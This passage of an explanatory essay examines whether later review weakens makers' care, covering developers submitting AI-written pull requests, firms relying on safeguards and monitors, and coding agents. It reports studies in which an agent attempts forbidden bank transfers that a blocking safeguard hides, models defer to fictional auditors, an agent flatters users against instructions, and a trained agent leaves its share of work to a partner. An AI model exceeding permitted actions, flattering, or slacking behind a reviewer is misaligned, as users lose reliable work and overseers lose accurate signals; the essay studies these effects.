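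Publicity may weaken this effect. Sonntag and Zizzo (2018) note that people's contributions to joint work typically decline over time. In their laboratory and online experiments on team production, the decline was smaller when accountability did not force people to learn about colleagues who were doing less. If that holds in factories, managers would do better to return defects privately to the person who made them than to post everyone's totals on the wall.

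Makers may also learn from having their defects returned, but neither Marks's job changes in the 1950s nor the Berlin experiments isolated this effect. During the work, the Berlin researchers did not tell first inspectors what a colleague had found. Measuring the effect would require two groups of makers who both expect to answer for their errors, with only one group getting its defective parts back in time to learn from them.

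## Builders who rely on later review of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

In the Berlin experiments, the people who worked first searched for defects themselves, but a developer who uses an AI agent can hand over code that no person has written or read. The developer describes a change, the agent writes and tests it, and the result becomes a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the product.

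The agent writes the code, but the developer decides when it is ready. To the reviewers, then, the developer is the maker, and any reading or testing the developer does before submitting is the self-check. A firm that builds or deploys agents faces a similar choice on a larger scale. It can improve the agent until it rarely does anything harmful, or it can rely on filters, monitors and human approvers to stop the harm. The evidence about developers is much better than that about firms.

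### Complaints from reviewers

Developers use "slop" to mean low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied how developers talk about it. In September 2025 they searched three Reddit programming forums and the discussion site Hacker News for the exact phrase "ai slop" and collected 1,154 posts. A coding agent labelled the posts by theme, and one of the researchers checked every label and changed 234 of them. In total, 978 posts fitted at least one of 15 themes. The most common themes were the pressures that lead people to produce slop (256 posts), the limits of the tools (227) and possible remedies (226).

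One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. One reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked the submitters whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it because they did not.

Baltes and colleagues compare this to the overuse of a common pasture. The submitter saves time by leaving more work to reviewers and maintainers. As in the parts example, the burden shifts to someone else, and here the reviewers do the repairs for free.

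The posts are good evidence that some developers submit code without checking it themselves, but they don't show how many do. The search found only people who used the word "slop", and the researchers dropped one thread because it dealt with successful uses of AI. The posts are also weak evidence about motive, because a reviewer can often tell that nobody has read the code, but not whether the submitter would have read it without a reviewer.

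### Reviewability debt

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had reviewed code and had some experience of AI-written pull requests. They distinguish correct changes from reviewable ones. A correct change is hard to review if it arrives with no stated reasons, no evidence of testing and nobody to maintain it. They call these missing pieces reviewability debt, because the reviewer has to supply them before judging the code.

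The respondents said they would put effort into reviewing AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, somebody had tested it beyond the automatic checks, the submitter answered questions, and a particular person would own it after the merge.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same survey's answers to matching questions about code written by people and code written by AI.

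| Reviewers who said they would | For human-written code | For AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Count their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |

People do not always do what they say in surveys, but if these reviewers do, a careless submitter who uses AI is more likely to have the work blocked than one who writes by hand. A caught defect then has worse consequences for the submitter, which should encourage submitters to check their own work. The survey covered reviewers, so it is not evidence of whether submitters did so.

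### Cheap code and the self-check

The complaints and the survey show that reviewers have more work, but this doesn't establish that developers take less care because reviewers exist. A hypothetical example shows how the load could grow without any change in how much developers trust their reviewers.

Suppose a developer needs four hours to write a change by hand and another hour to check it. Reviewers spend half an hour on each submission. They accept 90 percent of the checked changes and 30 percent of the unchecked ones, and reject the rest outright. An agent then cuts the developer's writing time to ten minutes and changes nothing else.

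| How the developer works | Developer's time per accepted change | Reviewers' time per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, no self-check | 800 minutes | 100 minutes |
| By hand, with self-check | 333 minutes | 33 minutes |
| With an agent, no self-check | 33 minutes | 100 minutes |
| With an agent, with self-check | 78 minutes | 33 minutes |

Developers who check their own handwritten code before review save time, because each rejection wastes four hours of writing. When an agent writes the code, a rejection wastes only ten minutes, so the developer saves time by skipping the self-check and sending every change to reviewers. The team as a whole then spends 133 minutes on each accepted change, compared with 111 when developers check first.

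In Hendrickson's loop, developers tested less after their company enlarged the test team. In this example, the reviewers and their standards stay the same, and the only difference is the effort it takes to write code. Review still matters, because submitting everything benefits developers only while someone else does the sorting. But a flood of careless pull requests after agents arrived does not show that review made developers careless. That would require comparing the same developers with and without required review.

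### When the agent writes nearly everything

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of real work with coding agents from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and whether the agent or a person wrote each line of the final code.

In 41.1 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the code that the developer kept, a practice known as vibe coding. Over eight months, the share rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent. In another 25 percent, the developer wrote all of the code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code.

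Baumann and colleagues then ran a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, before and after each change. Vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per line as handwritten code, and about 3.2 times as many as code that person and agent wrote together. Reviewers would have to catch about 74 percent of the weaknesses in vibe-coded changes for users to receive no more weaknesses per line than they would from unreviewed handwritten code. If reviewers catch the same share in both kinds of code, users still receive about 3.8 times as many per line from vibe-coded changes.

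The ratio mixes the agent's skill with the developer's care. It may also reflect the kind of work, since people may choose vibe coding for tasks where such weaknesses are common. Two other figures are more direct evidence of care, but they suggest different conclusions. Developers kept 65.0 percent of the lines the agent wrote when vibe coding, compared with 55.9 percent when they shared the writing, which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better output or less scrutiny. Yet across all sessions, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, so most of them were paying attention.

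The developers volunteered to publish their sessions, so they are unusual and perhaps more careful than most. The study does not relate its findings to whether a colleague would review the change. Someone could examine that with the same logs by sorting the repositories by whether they require an outside reviewer.

### Counts of reviews that disagree

Studies conflict on how often people review agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0 percent of the merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, reports that about 80 percent of those without AI received a human review, and that the share was typically 8.1 points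 lower for those with AI. Weighting by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific submitters produce most of it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without AI.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by humans. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found less discussion of agents' work. They also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same share as for human-written pull requests.

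Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a review. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, only the developer who had started the agent examined 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, while nobody but the author examined 21.5 percent of human-written ones. People review agents' work more often than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. In factory terms, the developer's reading is both a later review of the agent's work and a self-check by the submitter.

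Because of this instability, Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners say about causes. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 and had a language model extract claims from them under a neutral instruction, one to look for harm from AI and one to look for benefit. The researchers then assembled the claims by hand into a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its main claim is that AI's effect on software through review depends on how expert the people are and how the team organises its reviewing.

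That resembles the result for the parts maker, where the same inspector makes one worker careless and another careful, depending on who pays for a caught defect. But this is a theory of what people believe. Three thousand documents can repeat the same mistake, and some of these were written by people selling review tools or may have been written by a language model. Agarwal and colleagues offer the links as hypotheses for others to test.

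### A company that doubled its output

The best before-and-after evidence comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and controls for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

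| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers did much less work on each change, but the code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. If developers had stopped checking their work while reviewers stopped reading it, more changes would probably have failed and been undone.

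The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose by two-thirds. The number of undone changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while output per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so users got more features for each failure but also more failures. Developers undo a change when something breaks soon and obviously. A slow security leak or code that nobody can maintain would not appear in these figures, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to the tools and had many new repositories, where AI helped most.

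The study is evidence against the idea that developers who use agents soon introduce large numbers of defects into a product. It does not test whether later review weakens care, because the company kept later review throughout, replacing part of its human review with a great deal of automated review. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while total volume tripled, so their number grew about ninefold, but a program had reviewed most of the later ones.

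The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and to have approved the additional pull requests without it.

### Rules that make the submitter answer

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, argues that a developer's job is to deliver code they have shown to work. In his view, someone who submits a large change without testing it leaves the real work to the reviewer. He also argues that a person has to answer for the result because nobody can hold a computer to account.

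Many developers seem to think that humans remain accountable for the work of coding agents. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed what four early adopters, including Willison, published about their work in 2025, then surveyed other developers in 2026. In both years accountability stayed with the human, even though agents did more of the work in 2026.

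Open-source projects have begun to write policies on AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. They also tracked 92 files that deal only with AI, 84 of which were created in 2026. About 83 percent of the policies allow or encourage AI-written code, and 15 percent forbid it. Two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the change. The submitter is explicitly accountable for the change under 43 percent of the policies, and no policy releases the submitter from accountability.

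PostHog's rule for contributors is typical: "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain". The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, forbid the automatic note that credits an AI tool as co-author and want contributors to take ownership of every line. A few projects are more lenient. Gemini Voyager's policy, for example, does not require contributors to fully understand every line their agent wrote.

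A developer in the slop discussions quoted a similar company rule, "Ownership of a PR always rests with you". The rule also forbids staff to shift responsibility to AI. This one quotation doesn't show how many companies have such a rule or enforce it.

A rule of this kind changes a developer's calculation only if breaking it carries a penalty. In the example with the agent, the self-check saves time overall once the developer loses more than 20 minutes to each rejection, on top of the ten minutes of writing. Projects penalize violations in several ways. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures in the policies, including 91 that closed the pull request with little or no review, 39 that banned the user and 26 that refused work from fully autonomous agents. Kilo Code, a project that makes a coding agent, asks contributors to open no more than three pull requests at a time, so a careless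 one takes a place that a good one could have had. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, puts offenders on a public list that other projects can use.

Closing a bad pull request unread mostly protects the reviewers, since the submitter loses no more than in an ordinary rejection. A ban is a serious loss for a regular contributor but barely affects someone who contributes once. The rules are therefore likely to work best on people who plan to keep contributing, who probably needed them least.

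Nobody seems to have measured the first-pass defect rate before and after such a rule. Rahman and colleagues mention a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects with an explicit policy had more disclosure of AI use, fuller discussion in review and some differences in code quality. But a project may write a policy because it is already well run or because it recently had problems, and either could produce a difference. Because projects adopted their policies at different times, a researcher could run a better test by comparing the share of acceptable submissions before and after each project adopted its policy with the share at projects that had not yet adopted one.

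### What submitters manage to check

Ownership also requires the submitter to be able to judge the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers found agent-written code hard to review and settled for efficient oversight instead of perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who does this has followed a rule to test the code but may still not know what it does, especially if the agent wrote the tests.

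Some of what agents do gets no careful review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about reviewing code and approving the actions that agents ask permission to take, such as running a command or opening a file. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

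An AI agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by opening a file, without changing a line of the submitted code. The reviewer of the pull request cannot catch these actions, just as a meat inspector cannot see Salmonella, so the developer is the only check. If developers adjusted their scrutiny to what later review could catch, they would check the agent's actions most closely and its code less closely. Many of Wu and colleagues' respondents did the opposite. Habit and the number of permission requests may explain this better than reliance on colleagues. The sample is not representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, hurried or otherwise suspect.

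### The proposal to end human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, draws the opposite conclusion from the same overload. In *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), he argues that people should stop reviewing most code because agents can now do it better and more cheaply. He thinks the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, is the worst arrangement. The code looks right, the tests pass, and reading it properly takes too much effort, so the person signs, and the team has waited for an approval that assures it of nothing. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is unsure. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to answer.

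Figures from He and colleagues partly support Monperrus, since the share of changes with a human comment nearly halved. But at the same company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than the same author's other work in the same month and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge, so some reviewers were evidently still reading. Monperrus presents no new data, and much of his evidence concerns how well agents fix known bugs, which is a different skill from finding unknown ones.

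Monperrus recognises that a reviewing agent may overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. Suppose, for illustration, that a change contains 100 defects, 30 of which this family of models cannot recognise. A reviewing agent that finds 90 percent of the others leaves 37 defects, which is better than a human reviewer who finds half of all the defects and leaves 50. If the human reads the change after the agent and finds half of the remaining defects, about 18 are left. Adding more agents from the same family can never reduce the number below 30. Keeping the human reviewer therefore helps only if that person still reads the changes, and Monperrus doubts that this will happen.

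His plan would replace one later reviewer with another rather than give checking back to the makers, as Toyota did. A developer who skips the self-check because somebody else will look could skip it just as easily under his plan. Interviews suggest that the replacement might matter in other ways. Engineers in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) said review by colleagues was a strong reason to meet expectations, and one recalled how pleased a reviewer had looked at some extra effort. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers spoke of quality as a shared duty when colleagues reviewed their code and as a personal one when a language model did. A machine reviewer might therefore reduce diffusion of responsibility but also remove the wish to impress a colleague, and interviews cannot show which effect is larger.

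### Firms that rely on overseers

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green, who studies how public agencies use algorithms, argues that such rules can make flawed systems seem acceptable. People are bad at noticing when an algorithm is wrong, so the overseer protects the public less than intended. The rule still lets an agency adopt a doubtful system, point to the overseer as the safeguard, and blame the overseer when the system fails. Green proposes that the agency first justify using the system and show that its planned oversight works.

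Some evidence supports his view of overseers. In Cymek's simulated chemical plant, even people working alone left 22 percent of the automated diagnoses unverified. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human control over high-risk systems, assume that oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice.

Green also claims that the rule lets worse systems through, which is the product claim applied to institutions. This is plausible, because an agency that can blame the overseer has less to lose from a bad system. A test would compare the systems that agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule and count the errors that reach the public in each case.

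### Blocked attempts that nobody counts

An automatic safeguard can also leave a firm knowing less about its agent. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a simulated bank ledger. The rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger payment to get under the limit. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only talk, but with a working transfer tool it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63 percent of ordinary cases and 85 percent of ambiguous ones.

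The researchers ran the cases with software that either blocked forbidden transfers or recorded them and let them through. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 percent of cases with blocking and completed one in 41 percent without it. The gap between these percentages is hard to interpret because they measure different things under different conditions. The 82 percent matters more, because a firm that used blocking and counted only completed transfers would miss these attempts and conclude that its agent followed the rule.

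Suppose a firm's agent handles 10,000 payments a day and attempts 200 forbidden ones, and a safeguard stops 99 percent of those, so two get through. A new version of the agent attempts 400, and four get through. The firm may not notice that its agent has become twice as bad, because a rise from two to four in a day could easily be chance. If the safeguard records every attempt it blocks and somebody reads the record, the firm immediately sees the number rise from about 200 to about 400. In Shingo's terms, using the safeguard only to block payments is judgment inspection, and also reading its record is informative inspection.

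Yu and colleagues tested two models, both now old, on one simulated task. Their experiment shows that a safeguard can hide a high first-pass defect rate from anyone who looks only at outcomes. It does not show whether firms look only at outcomes, or whether they work less on an agent's behaviour once the safeguard is in place.

Builders' incentive to improve an agent depends on who bears the consequences when a safeguard blocks its action. If the safeguard stops a payment, the firm running the agent has a customer whose payment failed, which gives it a reason to want a better agent. If a separate company built the underlying model, that company may never hear about the blocked payment. It is in the position of a parts maker whose rejects go to someone else's repair crew, unless the firm running the agent complains or switches to another model.

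### What firms have not published

OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitoring is a layer behind alignment, which is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. That puts prevention ahead of inspection, as Deming did. However, OpenAI has a strong interest in appearing careful, and its stated priorities do not show how it divides its people and money between alignment and monitoring.

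Evidence is missing on whether a firm does less to improve its agent after it adds monitors or human approvers. Green makes an argument about incentives, and Yu and colleagues show that a safeguard can hide failures, but neither measures firms' effort. Surveys of developers cannot answer the question, because a developer who skips a self-check and a company that cuts its safety training are making different decisions, and different people are watching them.

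A firm could supply much of the evidence by testing each version of its agent in a sealed simulation with the safeguards switched off, and publishing how often the agent attempted something forbidden. If the rate stopped falling, or rose, soon after the firm added a monitor, that would suggest the firm was taking less care. The firm would have to keep the agent's tools the same across tests, because Llama 3.1 went from perfect compliance to frequent violations when the only change was a working transfer button.

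## Agents that expect their work to be checked, 2025 to 2026

Both the developer who submits an agent's code and the agent itself are makers, since the agent writes the code, tests it and reports that the work is done. An agent that tested less because its instructions mentioned a reviewer would be leaving quality to the inspector, as critics accused factory workers of doing.

Most of the reasons people might take less care when their work is checked don't apply to an agent. Good inspectors made the parts maker careless because a defect cost the maker less if it was caught than if it escaped. An agent at work has no wages to lose and no free time to spend on repairs, and whoever runs it pays for the extra computing. The agent loses nothing from either kind of defect, so a better reviewer doesn't give it the parts maker's reason to be careless.

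Agents also learn differently from machinists. A machinist who gets his bad parts back can do better next month, but a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, usually stay fixed after training. An agent that starts each task in a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one unless somebody saves notes for it.

A later check could still affect how carefully an agent works, through its instructions or its training. Language models learn from human writing, in which people sometimes relax when they know their work will be checked, so a prompt that mentions a reviewer might bring out similar behaviour. During training, rewards shape a model much as pay shapes a worker, so a reviewer who repairs the work before it is scored can change what the model learns.

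### Telling a model that auditors will follow

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that named AI auditors would evaluate their output and correct any logical errors. Each model had to find an identification code by linking three facts, such as a login session, a token and a signature, scattered through made-up system logs. Every prompt began with a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess. The researchers surrounded the puzzle with questions for AI assistants, software fault reports or chatbot conversations, each drawn from a different benchmark.

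The auditors existed only in the prompt. When the prompt named one auditor, it included no opinion about the answer. When it named two, three or five, it stated that they had all agreed on the wrong code. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the nine combinations of model and text.

| Model and surrounding text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion | Two auditors who agree on the wrong code | Five auditors who agree on the wrong code |
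|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software faults | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, assistant questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, software faults | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, chatbot conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |

The column with one auditor is close to a test of the care claim, because the only change is that a reviewer will correct the model's errors. In eight of the nine combinations, accuracy changed by 4 points or less. Five of those eight started with a perfect score, so they could not improve. The other three fell by 1 to 4 points. Each baseline comes from 100 puzzles, so chance could explain any one of these drops.

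A drop of a few points in accuracy can still mean a large increase in defects. Gemini's errors on the chatbot conversations rose from 13 to 17 in 100, an increase of almost a third. A reviewer would have to catch about a quarter of those 17 errors to leave users no worse off.

The exception is GPT-5.4 on chatbot conversations, where naming one auditor cut accuracy from 98 to 25 percent. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7 percent of these cases, so it was rarely copying the bad guess. Shehata and Li call this disengagement, because a second model labelled 86 percent of the answers as ignoring the suggestion. But the second model gave the same label to 95 percent of the answers when there was no auditor and GPT-5.4 was nearly always right, so the label doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.4 may have left the puzzle to the auditor, as the care claim would predict, or the sentence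 naming the auditor may have led it to answer the conversation instead of the puzzle.

### Yielding to auditors who have already agreed

Shehata and Li place the collapse in accuracy at about two auditors. Starting at two auditors, the prompt also includes a statement that they have agreed on the wrong code. Shehata and Li did not test two silent auditors, or one auditor who endorsed the wrong code, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of their agreement.

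They also propose a law for the collapse. Let *S* be the chance that the model gives the answer it worked out itself, and *S*₀ that chance with no auditors. Then

*S* = *S*₀ exp(−*HP*/γ),

where *P* is the total pressure from the auditors, *H* is the difficulty of the task and γ is the model's resistance. Every auditor adds something to *P*, with more weight for those the prompt names early, those whose brand carries authority and, usually, those from the model's own family. The model gives way more often than not once *P* exceeds (γ/*H*) ln(2*S*₀).

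In five of the six combinations that did not involve Claude, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and higher with three or five, whereas it would keep falling as auditors were added if they all counted equally. Shehata and Li correctly reply that the mix of auditors changed along with the number, but this also means that the figures don't test the law. The order of names in the prompt mattered in at least one case. On assistant questions, GPT-5.4 scored 37 percent when the prompt named Claude before GPT-5.4 and 61 percent when the order was reversed.

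A model can defer to auditors who agree with each other even if it puts just as much effort into its own work. Suppose its own derivation is right 98 percent of the time, and each auditor is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise falls for the planted code. If one auditor disagrees with the model, the model is still 84 percent likely to be right. If two auditors work independently and both disagree with it, that probability drops to 38 percent. A careful reasoner would therefore keep its answer when one auditor disagrees and switch when two do. In the experiment, switching was a mistake, because the logs in the prompt were enough to determine the answer.

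GPT-5.4 seemed to keep working on the puzzles about software faults. The judge scored how many of the three facts the model's reasoning cited, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.94 with no auditor and 3.40 with two, while accuracy fell from 100 to 23 percent. The model often found the facts and then reported the auditors' code anyway. A worker who slackens before an inspection skips the checking, but this model did much of it and then deferred to its reviewers. The two problems need different remedies, and a firm could fix the second by hiding the reviewers' opinions until the agent has answered, as Cymek hid one inspector's marks from the other.

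### Instructions that change what an agent checks

A single sentence in an agent's instructions can greatly change its checking. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from its tests and documentation. The table shows how often two of the models did so under four instructions.

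| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then deal with it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 88.5% | 80.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug before changing the code did not help, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The agents improved when the instruction also said that leaving the code unchanged was acceptable. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its score only from 61.5 to 65.8 percent.

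The better instruction mostly made the agents more reluctant to act, without making them much better at telling good code from bad. When the earlier fix was faulty, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 93.6 percent of cases under that instruction, compared with 77.3 percent with the bug report alone. A prompt that mentions a reviewer could have a similarly mixed effect, such as making an agent quicker to hand over unfinished work but also quicker to report a doubt.

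Agents also follow some instructions much better than others. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) studied an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that led young adults through four days of reflection about their careers. They compared 17,930 turns of conversation with the agent's instructions. The agent kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies. But it praised participants in half of its turns, although it was instructed not to flatter them, and it almost never followed its instruction to challenge them gently.

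This resembles what Marick's developers did when they wrote a program that recognised the acceptance tests. But Nepal and colleagues did their coding after the trial, and they do not report that anyone had told the agent about a check. The pattern has simpler explanations. A length limit is exact, whereas "challenge gently" leaves a lot to judgment. Instruction-following benchmarks also include only rules that a program can score, so developers probably notice when a new model gets worse at those and miss declines on other rules. Nepal and colleagues add that models learn to flatter partly from the human ratings used in training.

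The trial also shows that breaking a rule is different from harming a user. People who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans than people who answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. Praise had no detectable link to any outcome, but the participants the agent pressed most for a decision ended with the most doubt. Their doubt may partly explain the pressing, because the agent asked again when people hesitated, and people who hesitate probably have more doubts to begin with.

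### Two agents rewarded for one answer

Training can recreate the parts maker's problem. Suppose a company trains a writing agent alongside a reviewing agent that repairs 80 percent of its errors, and rewards the pair only for the final result. A correct draft earns 1 point and a wrong draft earns 0.8 on average, so getting the draft right is worth only 0.2 of a point, instead of the full point it would be worth without the reviewer. Ye's analyst lost the same 80 percent of the incentive when reviewers revised the first report. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward, and here careful drafting earns only a little more.

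Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found something similar in a pair of agents that solved maths problems. At each step, a planning agent set out what to do next and a reasoning agent carried it out. Both were copies of one model with different instructions. Training scored only the final answer and gave every turn the same credit. The reasoning agent came to leave almost all the work to the planner. It often summarised or copied the planner's message, and sometimes left its turn blank.

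The researchers measured how much a turn contributed by blocking the model from attending to that turn's text and comparing its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They expressed the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance that the next number is 12. If hiding the previous turn cuts this to 30 percent, the divergence is 0.79, and the turn mattered. If hiding it cuts the chance only to 88 percent, the divergence is 0.002, and the turn contributed almost nothing.

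Before training, both agents had a substantial influence on each other, but afterward the reasoning agent's influence was much weaker. The pair's score on a standard set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 percent, a difference of three problems, even though training should have raised it. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent, but the reasoning agent still contributed less than before training.

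Zhang, Li and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the training formula, which divides each solution's credit by its number of turns. If two correct solutions earn the same reward but one has two turns and the other has six, each turn of the short solution gets half the credit and each turn of the long one gets a sixth, so training reinforces the short solution's turns three times as strongly. Solutions in which the reasoning agent did nothing tended to be short, at least early in training, so training favoured them even though idleness was not a goal.

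Removing the division from the formula made the laziness milder but did not eliminate it, so the formula was one cause but not the only one. This is better evidence than the paper's argument that the formula also treats short wrong solutions leniently. By the same arithmetic, a short wrong solution takes a penalty three times as strong per turn, so the bias towards short solutions should appear only among the successful ones.

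They therefore added individual credit. For each turn, the new method measures how much the next turn depended on it, then averages this over turns with a similar meaning from other attempts so that a lucky phrase does not count for too much. A turn's reward combines this influence with the final result, because a confident mistake also influences the partner. The reasoning agent also earns credit for discarding its earlier output and starting again when that output has misled it. With these changes, the pair scored 78.4 percent.

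In Cymek's experiments, people who shared a task searched less when they expected only a team score and recovered when they expected individual feedback. The agents' result follows the same pattern, although the researchers built the cause into a formula and no agent knew it was sharing the credit. The case is less like factory inspection, because the two agents took turns on one job and neither handed finished work to a reviewer. The loss to the user was also small, at three problems in 500.

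Training a model against a checker can also teach it to satisfy the checker instead of doing the work well. A developer might do better to reward the model for recognising its own errors. For example, training could give 1 point for a correct result, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.3 for admitting that the work is not right. The model then scores higher on average by admitting this whenever its chance of being right is below 30 percent. Without the 0.3, submitting is never worse than admitting, however bad the work is. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, and current coding agents seem to be poor at this.

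### What an agent's own tests catch

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well agents check their own code when nobody else does. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent took each request in a new conversation, worked on the code left by the previous request, and submitted when it judged the work complete. Hidden tests then graded the submission, but the agent did not see the result.

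Ten agents completed between 66 and 84 percent of the requests in their chains. On average, the project passed every test at the end of only 51 percent of chains. The agents submitted once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. One reason may be that an agent that misreads a request, like a human developer who does the same, writes tests for what it built.

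When an agent's own tests catch few defects, skipping them does limited harm. Suppose an agent hands over 25 defective pieces of work in 100 after its tests have removed a tenth of the defects. If it stops testing because a reviewer will follow, it hands over about 28, and a reviewer who catches 11 percent of defects would make up the difference. The developers in Hendrickson's story had been removing something like half of their bugs before the testers arrived, so relaxing their own checks could do much more harm. Agents also run code while writing it, and an agent that stopped doing that too would do far more damage.

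The errors that slipped through caused problems later. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as requests that started from working code. When the code had been verified, agents did almost equally well whether an agent or a person had written it. Shingo's successive checks and Toyota's practice of stopping the line follow the same principle, that a defect is easiest to deal with before anyone builds on it.

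Cuadron and Gupta then tried a minimal outside check. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and given one attempt at a repair. Depending on the model, agents repaired 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests, compared with 8 to 30 percent when they moved on to the next request with no message. Average completion of chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. The repairs also broke some working code, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 percentage points.

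Giving agents more detailed feedback worked better than rejecting their work more times. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of rejection without explanation. An agent can therefore use feedback within a job even though it learns nothing from one job to the next.

False alarms harm agents' work less than they harmed that of the parts maker, who stopped taking care when inspectors sent back too many good parts. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98 percent of the needless repairs left it working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced project completion by at most 2 points. An agent does not get discouraged, so a firm can use a stricter inspector for agents than for people, as long as someone pays for the computing.

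### Separate reviewing agents

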